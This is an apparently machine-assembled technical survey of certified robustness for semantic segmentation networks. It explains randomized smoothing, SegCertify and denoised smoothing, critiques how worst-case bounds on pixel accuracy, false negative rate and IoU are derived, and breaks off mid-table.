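# Certified Robustness for Semantic Segmentation: Worst-Case Bounds on Pixel Accuracy, False Negative Rate and Class IoU

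## Segmentation metrics and what a worst-case bound says about them

Semantic segmentation, which is used in autonomous driving and medical imaging, assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but a small crafted change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice, can corrupt most of the labels. Research on certified robustness tries to produce a certificate, which is a proven bound on how much any attack within a stated budget can change a model's output. For segmentation, a certificate is most useful when it bounds the metrics engineers already use to judge a network, namely pixel accuracy, the false negative rate and intersection over union (IoU).

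Attacks on segmentation networks date from 2017. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack that repeatedly sums gradients over all the pixels still labelled correctly and shifts the image accordingly. On Pascal VOC, a set of internet photographs, it cut one network's mean IoU from 65.49% to 4.09%. Randomly shuffling the same perturbation, which kept its size but destroyed its arrangement, brought the score back to 65.47%. Accuracy under random noise is therefore almost no guide to the worst case. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes perturbations by Metzen and colleagues that remove pedestrians from road scenes and work even on images the attacker has not seen. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik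 and Torr, 2017) compared eight architectures and found that shifts of just a quarter of a grey level caused errors in all of them.

Newer networks are more accurate but not much more robust to attacks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models, almost all of which fail completely when an attack can change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255 levels. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes existing models as significantly vulnerable.

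### From logits to metrics

At every pixel, a segmentation network computes one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. Suppose the logits at some pixel are 4.1 for road, 3.6 for sidewalk and −0.5 for person. The label is road, and the margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest logits, is 0.5. An attack that lowers the road logit by 0.3 and raises the sidewalk logit by 0.3 changes the label to sidewalk. The same attack would not change the label at a pixel with a margin of 5. If the network has a known Lipschitz constant, a bound on how far its output can move per unit of change in its input, we can use each pixel's margin to calculate how small an input change must be to guarantee that the label stays the same.

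All the metrics come from counting pixels. For a given class, a true positive (TP) is a pixel of that class with the right label, a false negative (FN) is a pixel of that class with some other label, and a false positive (FP) is a pixel of another class that the network assigns to this one. Then

$$\text{pixel accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct pixels}}{\text{all pixels}},\qquad \text{FNR}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

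FNR is the false negative rate, and mIoU is the class IoU averaged over all classes. Here is a 4 by 4 image with road (R), car (C) and person (P):

```
truth         prediction
R R C C       R R C C
R R C C       R R C R
R P R R       R P R R
R P R R       R R P R
```

The network gets 13 of 16 pixels right, a pixel accuracy of 81.3%. The classes fare quite differently:

| Class | True pixels | TP | FP | FN | FNR | IoU |
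|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 10% | 75% |
| Car | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 75% |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 33.3% |

The mIoU is 61.1%. If an attacker then turns the one remaining correct person pixel into road, pixel accuracy falls only to 75%, but the person FNR rises to 100%, the person IoU falls to zero and the mIoU falls to 48.1%. Likewise, for a full-size image, a proof that at least 80% of pixels stay correct still allows every person to be missed if people cover no more than a fifth of the image, and in street scenes they usually cover far less.

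For a single class, IoU is a stricter score than 1 − FNR because its denominator also includes false positives. IoU therefore cannot exceed 1 − FNR, so a proven lower bound of 60% on a class's IoU guarantees that its FNR is at most 40%. A low FNR does not guarantee a high IoU. For example, a network that labels every pixel in the grid above as "person" has a person FNR of zero but a person IoU of only 2/16.

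Most of the street-scene results come from the Cityscapes dataset. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes how the images were recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, mainly in Germany, deliberately avoiding heavy rain and snow. The dataset has 5,000 finely labelled images of 2048 by 1024 pixels: 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Evaluation uses 19 classes and ignores pixels that annotators marked "void", for instance because they were unsure. Two annotators who labelled the same 30 images agreed on 98% of the non-void pixels, so the last couple of percentage points of pixel accuracy depend partly on the annotator's judgement.

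Cityscapes scores are pooled, meaning they are computed from pixel counts summed over the whole dataset rather than averaged over images. This makes a large difference for small objects. Suppose one image has 10,000 person pixels, of which the network finds 9,000, and another has a distant pedestrian of 100 pixels, all of which it misses, with no false positives in either image. The pooled IoU is 89.1%, while the average of the two per-image IoUs is 45%. Cordts and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards large objects and added a second score that gives more weight to the pixels of small objects. It weights each true positive and false negative pixel by the ratio of the average object size in its class to the size of its own object. The certification literature mostly uses the standard score.

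Pooling also complicates the worst case, because an attacker has a separate budget for each image, but the effect of one more false positive on IoU depends on the counts in all the other images. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) calls direct optimisation of mIoU intractable for this reason. It instead attacks the class-averaged value of 1 − FNR, which is an upper bound on mIoU.

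### How large is an l2 budget?

An l2 attack of budget ε adds a perturbation δ to the image, with one entry δᵢ for every colour value, subject to

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

The budget applies to the whole image at once. An attacker can concentrate it on a few values or spread it thinly. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 3,145,728 values, and if each lies between 0 and 1, a budget of ε = 0.1 allows any of the following:

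| Colour values changed | Change to each, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 |
| 300 (a patch of 10 by 10 pixels) | 1.5 |
| 650 | 1.0 |
| all 3,145,728 | 0.014 |

These are small changes. An 8-bit image file stores whole grey levels, so an attacker limited to such a file could change at most 650 of the 3.1 million values, by one level each. Changing every value by one level would require a budget of about 7.

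Most of the attack literature measures perturbations in the l∞ norm, which limits the change to each value but not how many values change. Sizes in l∞ and l2 are hard to compare, but an example gives the order of magnitude. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, show a Cityscapes image on which a perturbation of at most 0.53 grey levels per value makes a network mislabel more than 99% of the pixels. If every value changed by the full 0.53, the l2 length would be 5.2, about fifty times the budget in the table, though the actual length may well be smaller. Still, a certificate at ε = 0.1 can be sound without covering an attack of this kind.

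The same ε is also a different threat on datasets with different image sizes. In a 128 by 128 pixel image, ε = 0.1 spread evenly over all values changes each by 0.115 grey levels, eight times as much as in a 1024 by 1024 image.

### Attacks bound from above, certificates from below

Fix a network f, an image X with true labels Y, and a metric h for which higher is better. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, define the worst-case performance as

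$$h_\varepsilon(X,Y)=\min_{\|\tilde X-X\|\le\varepsilon} h\big(f(\tilde X),Y\big),$$

the lowest score that any permitted image X̃ can produce. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a network of practical size. What researchers can do is trap it between two numbers.

An attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case score. It measures the score on one permitted image, and the minimum over all permitted images cannot be higher. The minimum may be much lower, because a better attack may exist. Croce and colleagues gave several attacks the same number of steps against the same robustly trained Pascal VOC network, at an l∞ budget of 12 grey levels. The established attack CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correct, SegPGD left 45.3%, and their own ensemble of attacks left 28.1%. The CosPGD figure is therefore at least twice the true minimum, which may be below 28.1%. An attack result alone establishes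 the exact minimum only when it is 0%, since no score can go lower.

A certificate supplies the lower number, by an argument that covers every permitted image, including those that no attack has tried. It has the opposite weakness. The argument usually allows for more damage than a real image could cause, and the resulting floor can lie far below the true minimum. A certified accuracy of 30% does not mean that some attack reaches 30%. In short,

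$$\text{certified score}\;\le\;h_\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{score under the best known attack},$$

and the distance between the two ends is what remains unknown. For the false negative rate, where lower is better, the roles swap: the attack shows that the FNR can be at least so high, and the certificate proves that it can be no higher than some ceiling.

Massena and colleagues also separate two questions that a certificate can answer. One fixes the budget and asks for the worst performance, which is h_ε. The other fixes an unacceptable level of performance and asks for the smallest budget that pushes the network below it:

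$$R_\gamma(X,Y)=\inf\{\varepsilon : h_\varepsilon(X,Y)<\gamma\}.$$

Both questions can be answered from the same curve. Suppose worst-case pixel accuracy on an image is 95% with no attack, 80% at ε = 0.1 and 60% at ε = 0.3, falling steadily in between. The answer to the budget question at ε = 0.1 is then 80%, and the answer to the threshold question at γ = 60% is a budget of 0.3. A certificate for the threshold question is again a lower bound, here on the budget an attack needs to do the stated harm. The attack by Rony and colleagues searches for the smallest perturbation that flips 99% of the pixels, and any such perturbation it finds gives an upper bound on the budget needed. Most other work fixes the budget. The threshold question is arguably more natural for a safety engineer, who starts with a requirement such as "miss no more than 30% of the pixels of a person" and wants to find the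 budget.

### A million outputs and one image

A certificate for an image classifier covers one label, but a segmentation model labels every pixel, so a 1024 by 1024 image has 1,048,576 labels. Proving that none of them can change is infeasible in practice. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) point out in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* that a single unstable pixel makes such a proof impossible, and most images have many, typically along the borders between classes. Useful certificates therefore count the pixels whose labels provably cannot change.

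The large number of outputs also causes a statistical problem. Randomized smoothing predicts by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and each of its guarantees holds only with high probability. If each pixel's guarantee can fail with probability 0.001, a megapixel image could have about a thousand false guarantees. Computational demands also hinder both attackers and defenders. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB of memory to compute the gradients for one large network on one full-size Cityscapes image.

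The true labels fix the denominators of pixel accuracy and FNR, so the worst case for either metric is the one with the most errors among the relevant pixels. The denominator of IoU also depends on the predictions. An attacker can lower a class's IoU by removing true positives or by adding false positives. If a class has 900 true positives and a denominator of 1,000, removing one true positive gives 899/1,000, and adding one false positive gives 900/1,001. Removing the true positive lowers IoU slightly more, but adding the false positive may use less of the attacker's budget, and a valid bound has to cover every combination of the two.

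A segmentation model computes every pixel's label from the same image, so the attacker has to choose a single perturbation for all of them. This constraint helps the defender, and the main difference between certification methods is whether they use it. For example, suppose pixel A's label depends only on the left half of the image and pixel B's only on the right half. Flipping either label takes a perturbation of length 0.08 in the corresponding half, and the attacker's budget is ε = 0.1.

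A per-pixel bound lets the attacker use the full budget of 0.1 on each pixel separately. Flipping either A or B takes a perturbation of only 0.08, so the certified count is zero out of two. A collective certificate requires the attacker to use one perturbed image for both pixels. Flipping both takes a perturbation of 0.08 in each half, with a total length of √(0.08² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.113, which exceeds the budget. The certified count is therefore one out of two, which is also the exact worst case here.

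In general form, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, write the difference as the position of the minimum:

$$\min_{\tilde X}\sum_n \mathbf 1\big[\text{pixel } n \text{ keeps its label on } \tilde X\big]\;\ge\;\sum_n\min_{\tilde X}\mathbf 1\big[\text{pixel } n \text{ keeps its label on } \tilde X\big].$$

On the left side, the attacker picks one image X̃ for all pixels, whereas the right side allows a different image for each pixel, which no real attacker can do. The per-pixel count is therefore always a valid bound, but often too pessimistic.

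How pessimistic the bound is depends on the network. If the predictions for A and B depend on the same patch, and the same brightening of that patch flips both, one perturbation of 0.08 is enough and a collective certificate does not improve the bound. If A flips only when the patch gets brighter and B only when it gets darker, no perturbation can flip both at once, whatever the budget. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) presents a collective certificate for networks that label the nodes of a graph, where each label depends only on nearby nodes. On one citation dataset, it raised the average number of certifiable changes from 7 to 351. Images are less favourable because modern segmentation networks tend to use the whole image to label each pixel.

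A collective certificate can improve on the per-pixel count only if it uses more than each pixel's radius, a proven lower bound on the budget needed to change that pixel's label. If only the radii are known, a perturbation of length ε exceeds every radius smaller than ε at the same time, whatever its direction, so the collective count equals the per-pixel count. The two-pixel example avoided this only because it specified where in the image each pixel was sensitive. The extra information can be either which parts of the input affect which pixel or how far all the logits can move together. SegCertify, the method of Fischer and colleagues and the first to certify large segmentation networks on street scenes, uses no such information. It counts pixel by pixel, and its contribution is in the statistics of testing a million votes at once.

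## SegCertify: a majority vote over noisy images for every pixel

SegCertify applies randomized smoothing, a method for certifying image classifiers, to every pixel of a segmentation. It needs only the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image, so it works with any architecture, but it must run the network a hundred or more times to certify one image.

### Smoothing a single label

Suppose a classifier f gives each image one label. Its smoothed version g adds Gaussian noise to the image, shifting every colour value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, and returns the label that f gives most often over all such noisy copies:

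$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far an attacker has to move the image to change this majority. An attack δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change much, however erratic f is. The worst case is a classifier that cuts the cloud with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that the attack pushes copies straight across it. A label with vote share p then drops to

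$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 0.25, for example, an attack of length 0.1 can cut a share of 90% to 81% but no lower. The label keeps its majority as long as the expression stays above one half, which is the case for every attack shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For p = 90% this radius is 0.32. Cohen and colleagues also proved that vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer attack, some classifier with the same shares on x changes its majority label.

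Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. It uses a small sample of noisy copies to pick the likely winner, then a larger, fresh sample to compute a lower confidence bound on the winner's share. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with one label each, Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies for the first step and 100,000 for the second, which took 110 seconds per image. They certified 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5, with at most a 0.1% chance per image that the certificate was false.

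The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. At σ = 0.25, a typical colour value shifts by 64 grey levels, and the noise over a whole Cityscapes image has an l2 length of about 627, compared with a certified radius of 0.17. A network trained only on clean photographs tends to fail on such noisy images, so practitioners usually train it with noise of the same strength.

### Two extensions that fail

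Fischer and colleagues show why two obvious ways of applying a majority vote over noisy images to a segmentation network don't work. The first, which they call JointClass, treats the complete label map as a single class and selects the most common map. A single pixel that flips in half of the noisy copies then rules out any certificate, and so can many slightly unstable pixels. If 1,000 pixels each deviate independently in 1% of copies, the most common map has a share of only about 0.004%.

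The other, IndivClass, runs the classifier procedure once per pixel, reusing the same noisy copies, and takes the smallest pixel radius as the image's radius. It has the same weakness, since one abstention leaves the whole image without a certificate. False guarantees also accumulate over the 2,097,152 pixels of a Cityscapes image. Dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of pixels restores the overall guarantee, but makes the tests so strict that they need many more noisy copies.

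Fischer and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with 100 components, one of which had five times the error rate of the others. JointClass failed almost as soon as the error rate rose above zero. IndivClass worked until it could no longer show a majority for the component with the higher error rate. SegCertify certified nearly all components with 1,000 samples for each step, but with 100 it certified fewer as the error rate rose. Fischer and colleagues mainly attribute this to wrong guesses of the winning class. That seems unlikely for the other 99 components, because their error rate never exceeded 10%, and a majority of 100 votes is then almost never wrong. A more plausible cause is that the second sample was too small for the tests.

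### The algorithm

SegCertify fixes a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1. The smoothed model returns a class at a pixel only if that class has a vote share above τ. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the pixel uncertified. All labeled pixels share one certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), which the user knows before seeing the image. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R = 0.25 × 0.674 ≈ 0.17.

To decide which pixels clear the threshold, the algorithm goes through five steps:

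1. Segment a few noisy copies of the image (10 in the street-scene experiments) and note the most frequent class at each pixel as the candidate.
2. Segment n new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate at each pixel.
3. For each pixel, compute a p-value: the probability of getting at least this many votes if the candidate's true share were exactly τ.
4. Compare the p-values with levels that allow for the number of tests.
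5. Return the candidate at each pixel that passes, and abstain at the rest.

The second sample has to be new because a class may have won the first vote by luck, and reusing those votes would count that luck as evidence for the class. A wrong candidate doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it fails the test and SegCertify abstains on that pixel.

The simplest correction for many tests, due to Bonferroni, holds every p-value to the level α/N, where α is the permitted failure probability for the whole image and N the number of pixels. With α = 0.001 the level is 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A pixel with 100 unanimous votes has a p-value of 0.75¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹³ at τ = 0.75 and passes easily. At τ = 0.95 the same 100 votes give 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, which is nowhere near enough, and even a perfectly stable pixel fails. Higher thresholds therefore need more copies:

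| Threshold τ | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Unanimous votes needed on a Cityscapes image | Votes used by Fischer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 204 | 300 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 419 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 2,136 | 10,000 (smaller images only) |

In their results with 300 votes, certified accuracy fell gradually as τ rose to 0.92 and then dropped sharply, because by this calculation even 300 unanimous votes can pass the strictest level only up to τ = 0.931.

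SegCertify normally uses Holm's correction, which is never stricter than Bonferroni's. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. Neither correction assumes that the tests are independent, which matters because all the pixels share the same noisy copies. On a Cityscapes image with τ = 0.75, a pixel needs 98 of 100 votes to pass the strictest threshold, α/N. Holm's method accepts 97 once at least 77% of the pixels have passed, and 96 once 97% have. In the experiments, the gain was mostly a quarter of a percentage point or less, but Holm's correction reduced abstentions by 1.7 points when the network averaged its predictions over several image sizes.

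Although τ is nominally 75%, a pixel needs about 98 of 100 votes to get a label. A pixel with a true share of 90% is above τ, but it has only a 0.2% chance of getting 98 votes. With 1,000 votes, it would need only 840 and would almost always pass. Many abstentions therefore result from limited computing and are weak evidence about the network.

### What an attacker can still do to a certified pixel

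Writing f̄ᵢ for the thresholded model's output at pixel i, Fischer and colleagues state their guarantee as

$$\bar f_i(x+\delta)=\bar f_i(x)\quad\text{for all }\|\delta\|_2\le\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

at every pixel where the model does not abstain on x. Taken literally, this is false. The proof applies the theorem of Cohen and colleagues with p = τ, and that theorem only keeps the winning class above one half. The thresholded model needs it to stay above τ.

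If "road" has 76% of the votes at a pixel, with σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, an attack of length 0.1686, the full radius, can reduce its share to 51%. Road still has the majority, but the thresholded model abstains. An attack of length 0.008 can be enough to bring the share down to 75% and make the model abstain. A linear classifier with two classes reaches these values exactly.

Fischer and colleagues repeat the erroneous equation in their conference slides. Two later papers by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues restate the theorem for attacks strictly shorter than R: *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which uses SegCertify to certify which pixels matter most to a classifier's decision. The strict inequality does not fix the error, because the problem already arises for attacks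 much shorter than R.

The proof still shows that the majority label of a certified pixel cannot change within the radius. The thresholded model therefore returns either that label or an abstention. For example, an attacker can make the model abstain on a certified road pixel but cannot make it predict sidewalk.

Whether this matters depends on what the deployed system runs. Fischer and colleagues use the same procedure for certification and prediction. If a system runs SegCertify on each incoming image, it may abstain on far more pixels of an attacked image than the certificate for the clean image suggests. The certified accuracy is then not a lower bound on the share of pixels labeled correctly. Cohen and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness for classifiers that give each image a single label, where an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make their prediction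 procedure abstain at a high rate.

One remedy is to certify with the threshold but deploy the plain majority vote, which always returns a label. The certified accuracy is then a valid bound for an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a real system uses a finite number. At a true share of 51%, a vote over 100 copies picks the wrong one of two classes more than a third of the time. The other remedy is a stricter test on the clean image, where a pixel's share must start above 91% to stay above 75% under every attack up to 0.17. The worst case is probably rare in practice, because an attacker would need one perturbation perpendicular to the decision boundaries of a great many pixels, but a certificate is supposed to hold without such assumptions.

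### Results on street scenes

Fischer and colleagues trained HRNetV2, a standard segmentation network, with noise of σ = 0.25 and certified 100 Cityscapes images on a single graphics card. At a scale of one half, the network processes an image reduced to half its width and height, and its output is enlarged before certification.

| Model | Scale | Radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Abstentions | Seconds per image |
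|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1 | none | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Trained with noise, no vote | 1 | none | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0% | 0.5 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 11% | 93 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.90 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 14% | 205 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.50, τ = 0.75 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 40% | 92 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.50, τ = 0.75 | 1/2 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 10% | 76 |
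| SegCertify, σ = 0.50, τ = 0.95 | 1/2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 16% | 229 |

At a radius of 0.17, pixel accuracy is 9 points lower than the undefended network's, and mIoU is 22 points lower. Most of the loss comes from training with noise, which lowers accuracy by 6 points and mIoU by 24 before any voting. Rare and small classes presumably lose the most, since mIoU, which weights every class equally, drops more than pixel accuracy.

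At the higher noise level, σ = 0.50, accuracy falls to 0.34 on full-size images but is 0.86 at half size. Fischer and colleagues explain that shrinking the image removes noise. If the resizing averages blocks of four pixels, it halves the standard deviation to 0.25, the level used in training. Later methods also reduce the noise before segmentation, using a dedicated denoiser.

These radii are all small for images of this size. An attacker with a budget of 0.17 can change about 1,850 of the 6.3 million colour values by one grey level each, and a budget of 0.82 raises that to about 44,000.

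In their 2024 paper, Anani and colleagues reran SegCertify on 200 images and got similar figures at the radius of 0.17, with an accuracy of 0.89 and 7% abstentions. On 100 of those images, SegCertify abstained at 19.3% of the pixels on the boundary between two classes and 5.1% of the others. The higher rate at boundaries particularly affects poles and distant pedestrians, which consist largely of boundary pixels.

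The running time of 93 seconds is too long for live use on such hardware. Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid the sampling altogether. SegCertify spends about 30 of the 93 seconds computing p-values, and this time is easy to reduce. A vote over 100 copies can produce only 101 different counts, so a small table computed in advance would replace two million separate calculations.

On Pascal Context, a set of everyday photographs with 59 classes, the undefended network has an accuracy of 0.77 and an mIoU of 0.42. At a radius of 0.17, SegCertify has an accuracy of 0.55 and an mIoU of 0.22, and it abstains on 22% of the pixels.

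### From certified pixels to FNR and IoU

The certified accuracy counts an abstention as an error. Fischer and colleagues define it as the rate of correctly classified pixels, which leaves the denominator somewhat unclear, but their results show that it includes abstentions. Accuracy falls as the threshold becomes stricter, and it collapses when there are too few votes to certify anything. If abstentions were excluded, accuracy would tend to rise with a stricter threshold, because only the most confidently classified pixels would remain. The corresponding formula of Anani and colleagues explicitly divides by all N pixels.

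mIoU is more generous to abstention. For each image and class, Fischer and colleagues divide the overlap between predicted and true pixels by their union, without counting abstention as a class, and then average over images and classes. An abstained person pixel still belongs to the true "person" area, so it counts as a false negative for that class but never as a false positive for another. Abstaining at a wrongly labelled pixel therefore removes a false positive without adding a false negative, which is why SegCertify can have a higher mIoU than the network it is built on (0.59 against 0.57). Because the scores are averaged per image, they are not comparable with the pooled scores on the Cityscapes leaderboard.

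The mIoU reported for SegCertify is not a worst-case bound, because the certificate covers only the pixels that SegCertify labels. An attacker may push a pixel on which it abstained over the threshold into a wrong class, where it becomes a false positive.

A valid bound has to count every uncertified pixel against the model. Massena and colleagues remark that most certification methods bound only accuracy, but the set of certified pixels contains enough information for the other metrics too. For a class c, let

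- G be the number of true pixels of the class,
- A the number of those that SegCertify certifies as c,
- B the number of pixels of other classes that it wrongly certifies as c,
- U the number of uncertified pixels of other classes.

In the worst case the attacker removes every true positive outside A and turns every pixel in U into a false positive. For the majority-vote model this gives

$$\text{FNR}_c\le 1-\frac{A}{G},\qquad \text{IoU}_c\ge\frac{A}{G+B+U}.$$

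Each count is a limit that holds separately in every image, so summing the counts over a dataset gives bounds on the pooled metrics.

For a small class, the bound on FNR is much stronger than the bound on IoU. Suppose a Cityscapes image has 230,687 uncertified pixels, or 11%. It contains 20,000 person pixels, of which 16,000 are certified as person and 4,000 are uncertified. Another 500 pixels are wrongly certified as person. The person FNR is at most 20%, which is a meaningful guarantee. But the other 226,687 uncertified pixels belong to other classes and could all be predicted as person, so the lower bound on person IoU is only 16,000/247,187, or 6.5%. Fischer and colleagues' calculation would give 78% for the same image. The IoU bound is stronger for a large class. If the image has 800,000 road pixels, of which 780,000 are certified as road and 20,000 are uncertified, and another 5,000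 pixels are wrongly certified as road, the lower bound on road IoU is 77%.

The 6.5% is too pessimistic, because most uncertified pixels probably have their votes split between two classes other than person. For example, a pixel might get 60% of its votes for road, 38% for sidewalk and 2% for person. The argument of Cohen and colleagues bounds each share separately, so under an attack of 0.17, road keeps at least 34% and person gets at most 8%. The pixel may become sidewalk but cannot become person, so it could be removed from U. SegCertify does not run the extra tests needed to prove this, and they would have to share the same α.

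### One failure probability per image

The certificate for an image is false if at least one labelled pixel does not clear the threshold, which happens with probability at most α. This probability is only over the random noise that SegCertify draws. The bound applies to each image separately, so the chance of at least one false certificate can grow with the number of images. With α = 0.001, it may be as high as 9.5% for 100 images and 39% for the 500 images of the Cityscapes validation set.

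This hardly matters for an average over the dataset. If the noise is independent from image to image, there is a probability of about 99.8% that at most three of the 500 certificates are false. Even if every pixel in those three images were wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.6 points. Cohen and colleagues face the same issue with single labels. They call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy and show that the difference from the true value is negligible for small α.

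Guaranteeing that all 500 certificates hold at once requires an α of 0.000002 per image. The strictest significance level for a pixel then drops to about 10⁻¹². At τ = 0.75, a pixel still passes if all 100 votes agree, but fails if one differs.

Fischer and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee, which bounds the probability that more than a chosen number of pixels in an image have false certificates. On synthetic data with a million components, allowing one such error greatly increased the number of components certified. Allowing false certificates at up to 0.1% of the pixels in a Cityscapes image would lower the requirement at the strictest level from 98 votes to 94. The bound on pixel accuracy would then need a correction of only 0.1 points. But a bound for a single class has to allow for all 2,097 false certificates falling on that class, which would raise the limit on the person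 FNR in the example above from 20% to 30.5%.

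## Denoising and coarser labels: two ways to certify more pixels

SegCertify abstains on fewer pixels if a denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the image before the network segments it. The model can also return a coarser class, such as "vehicle", instead of abstaining when too few votes are for "car".

Certifying a larger radius requires stronger noise, and a network trained only on clean photographs segments noisy images poorly. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) ran SegCertify on such a network in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*. On full-size Cityscapes images with σ = 0.25, its accuracy was 0.18, although it abstained on only 8% of the pixels. Roughly three quarters of the pixels therefore had a certified but wrong label. This happened because the network made the same mistakes on nearly every noisy copy, and SegCertify certifies a label when enough of the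 votes agree, even if the label is wrong. Training with noise prevents this collapse but lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Removing the noise first

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoiser in front of an unchanged network. On ImageNet, this raised a standard classifier's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%, compared with 52% for a classifier trained with noise. They had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise of many strengths. With this model and a stronger classifier, they reached 71% certified accuracy at the same radius.

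Laousy and colleagues brought the idea to segmentation as DenoiseCertify. It processes each noisy copy as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise of strength σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion step whose noise matches σ, and rescale the noisy image accordingly.
3. Run the denoiser once to estimate the clean image.
4. Segment the estimate with an unmodified network and record the label of each pixel.

SegCertify's usual tests then decide which pixels get a certificate.

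Step 2 is necessary because a diffusion model expects a particular mixture of image and noise. At step t of its training, it sees

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. Randomized smoothing produces x + σz. Multiplying that by √a_t gives the right amount of image, and the amount of noise is also right if a_tσ² = 1 − a_t, or

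$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}.$$

This gives a_t = 0.94 for σ = 0.25 and a_t = 0.5 for σ = 1.0. Laousy and colleagues' model reaches a_t = 0.5 at step 258 of 1,000.

That step number raises a doubt about the reported radii. Diffusion models usually work with colour values from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the 0-to-1 range used for certified radii, so Carlini and colleagues halve their radii to make them comparable. With the standard noise schedule, σ = 1.0 matches step 258 on the wider scale but about step 400 on the 0-to-1 scale. Yet Laousy and colleagues use step 258 and report the full radius of 0.67. If they add the noise on the wider scale, their radii are twice as large as they should be for a comparison with SegCertify. If they add it on the 0-to-1 scale, the certificate is valid but the denoiser is set for the wrong amount of noise, which can reduce accuracy.

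Otherwise the certificate carries over from SegCertify, because the theorem behind it holds for any function that labels noisy images, including a denoiser followed by a network. The attacker can change the image only before the random noise is added, and knowing the denoiser's weights doesn't help. A poor denoiser lowers the vote shares and causes more abstentions, but it cannot make a certificate false. Salman and colleagues' denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, and they contrast it with earlier defences that tried to filter out the attack itself, which stronger attacks soon broke.

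Laousy and colleagues argue that denoising mitigates the theoretical limits of smoothing because it reconstructs the information destroyed by the noise. That claim seems too strong, because the denoiser receives only the noisy image and can only fill in something plausible where the noise has erased a detail. In their own test of repeated denoising, a flower pot and a person reading disappeared from a photograph when the model ran through all the steps, as it does when generating images. Denoising in a single step worked better, with an accuracy on Cityscapes of 0.77 instead of 0.70 at σ = 0.25, and 0.47 instead of 0.29 at σ = 1.0.

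### Where the 21 points come from

Laousy and colleagues tested 100 images from each dataset, with τ = 0.75 and 100 votes. They ran the denoiser with the noise-trained HRNet that SegCertify uses, and with a vision transformer (ViT), a larger and newer network trained only on clean images. Each cell shows accuracy and mIoU at the radius they report:

| Dataset | Radius | SegCertify | Denoiser + HRNet | Denoiser + ViT |
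|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.17 | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.41 |
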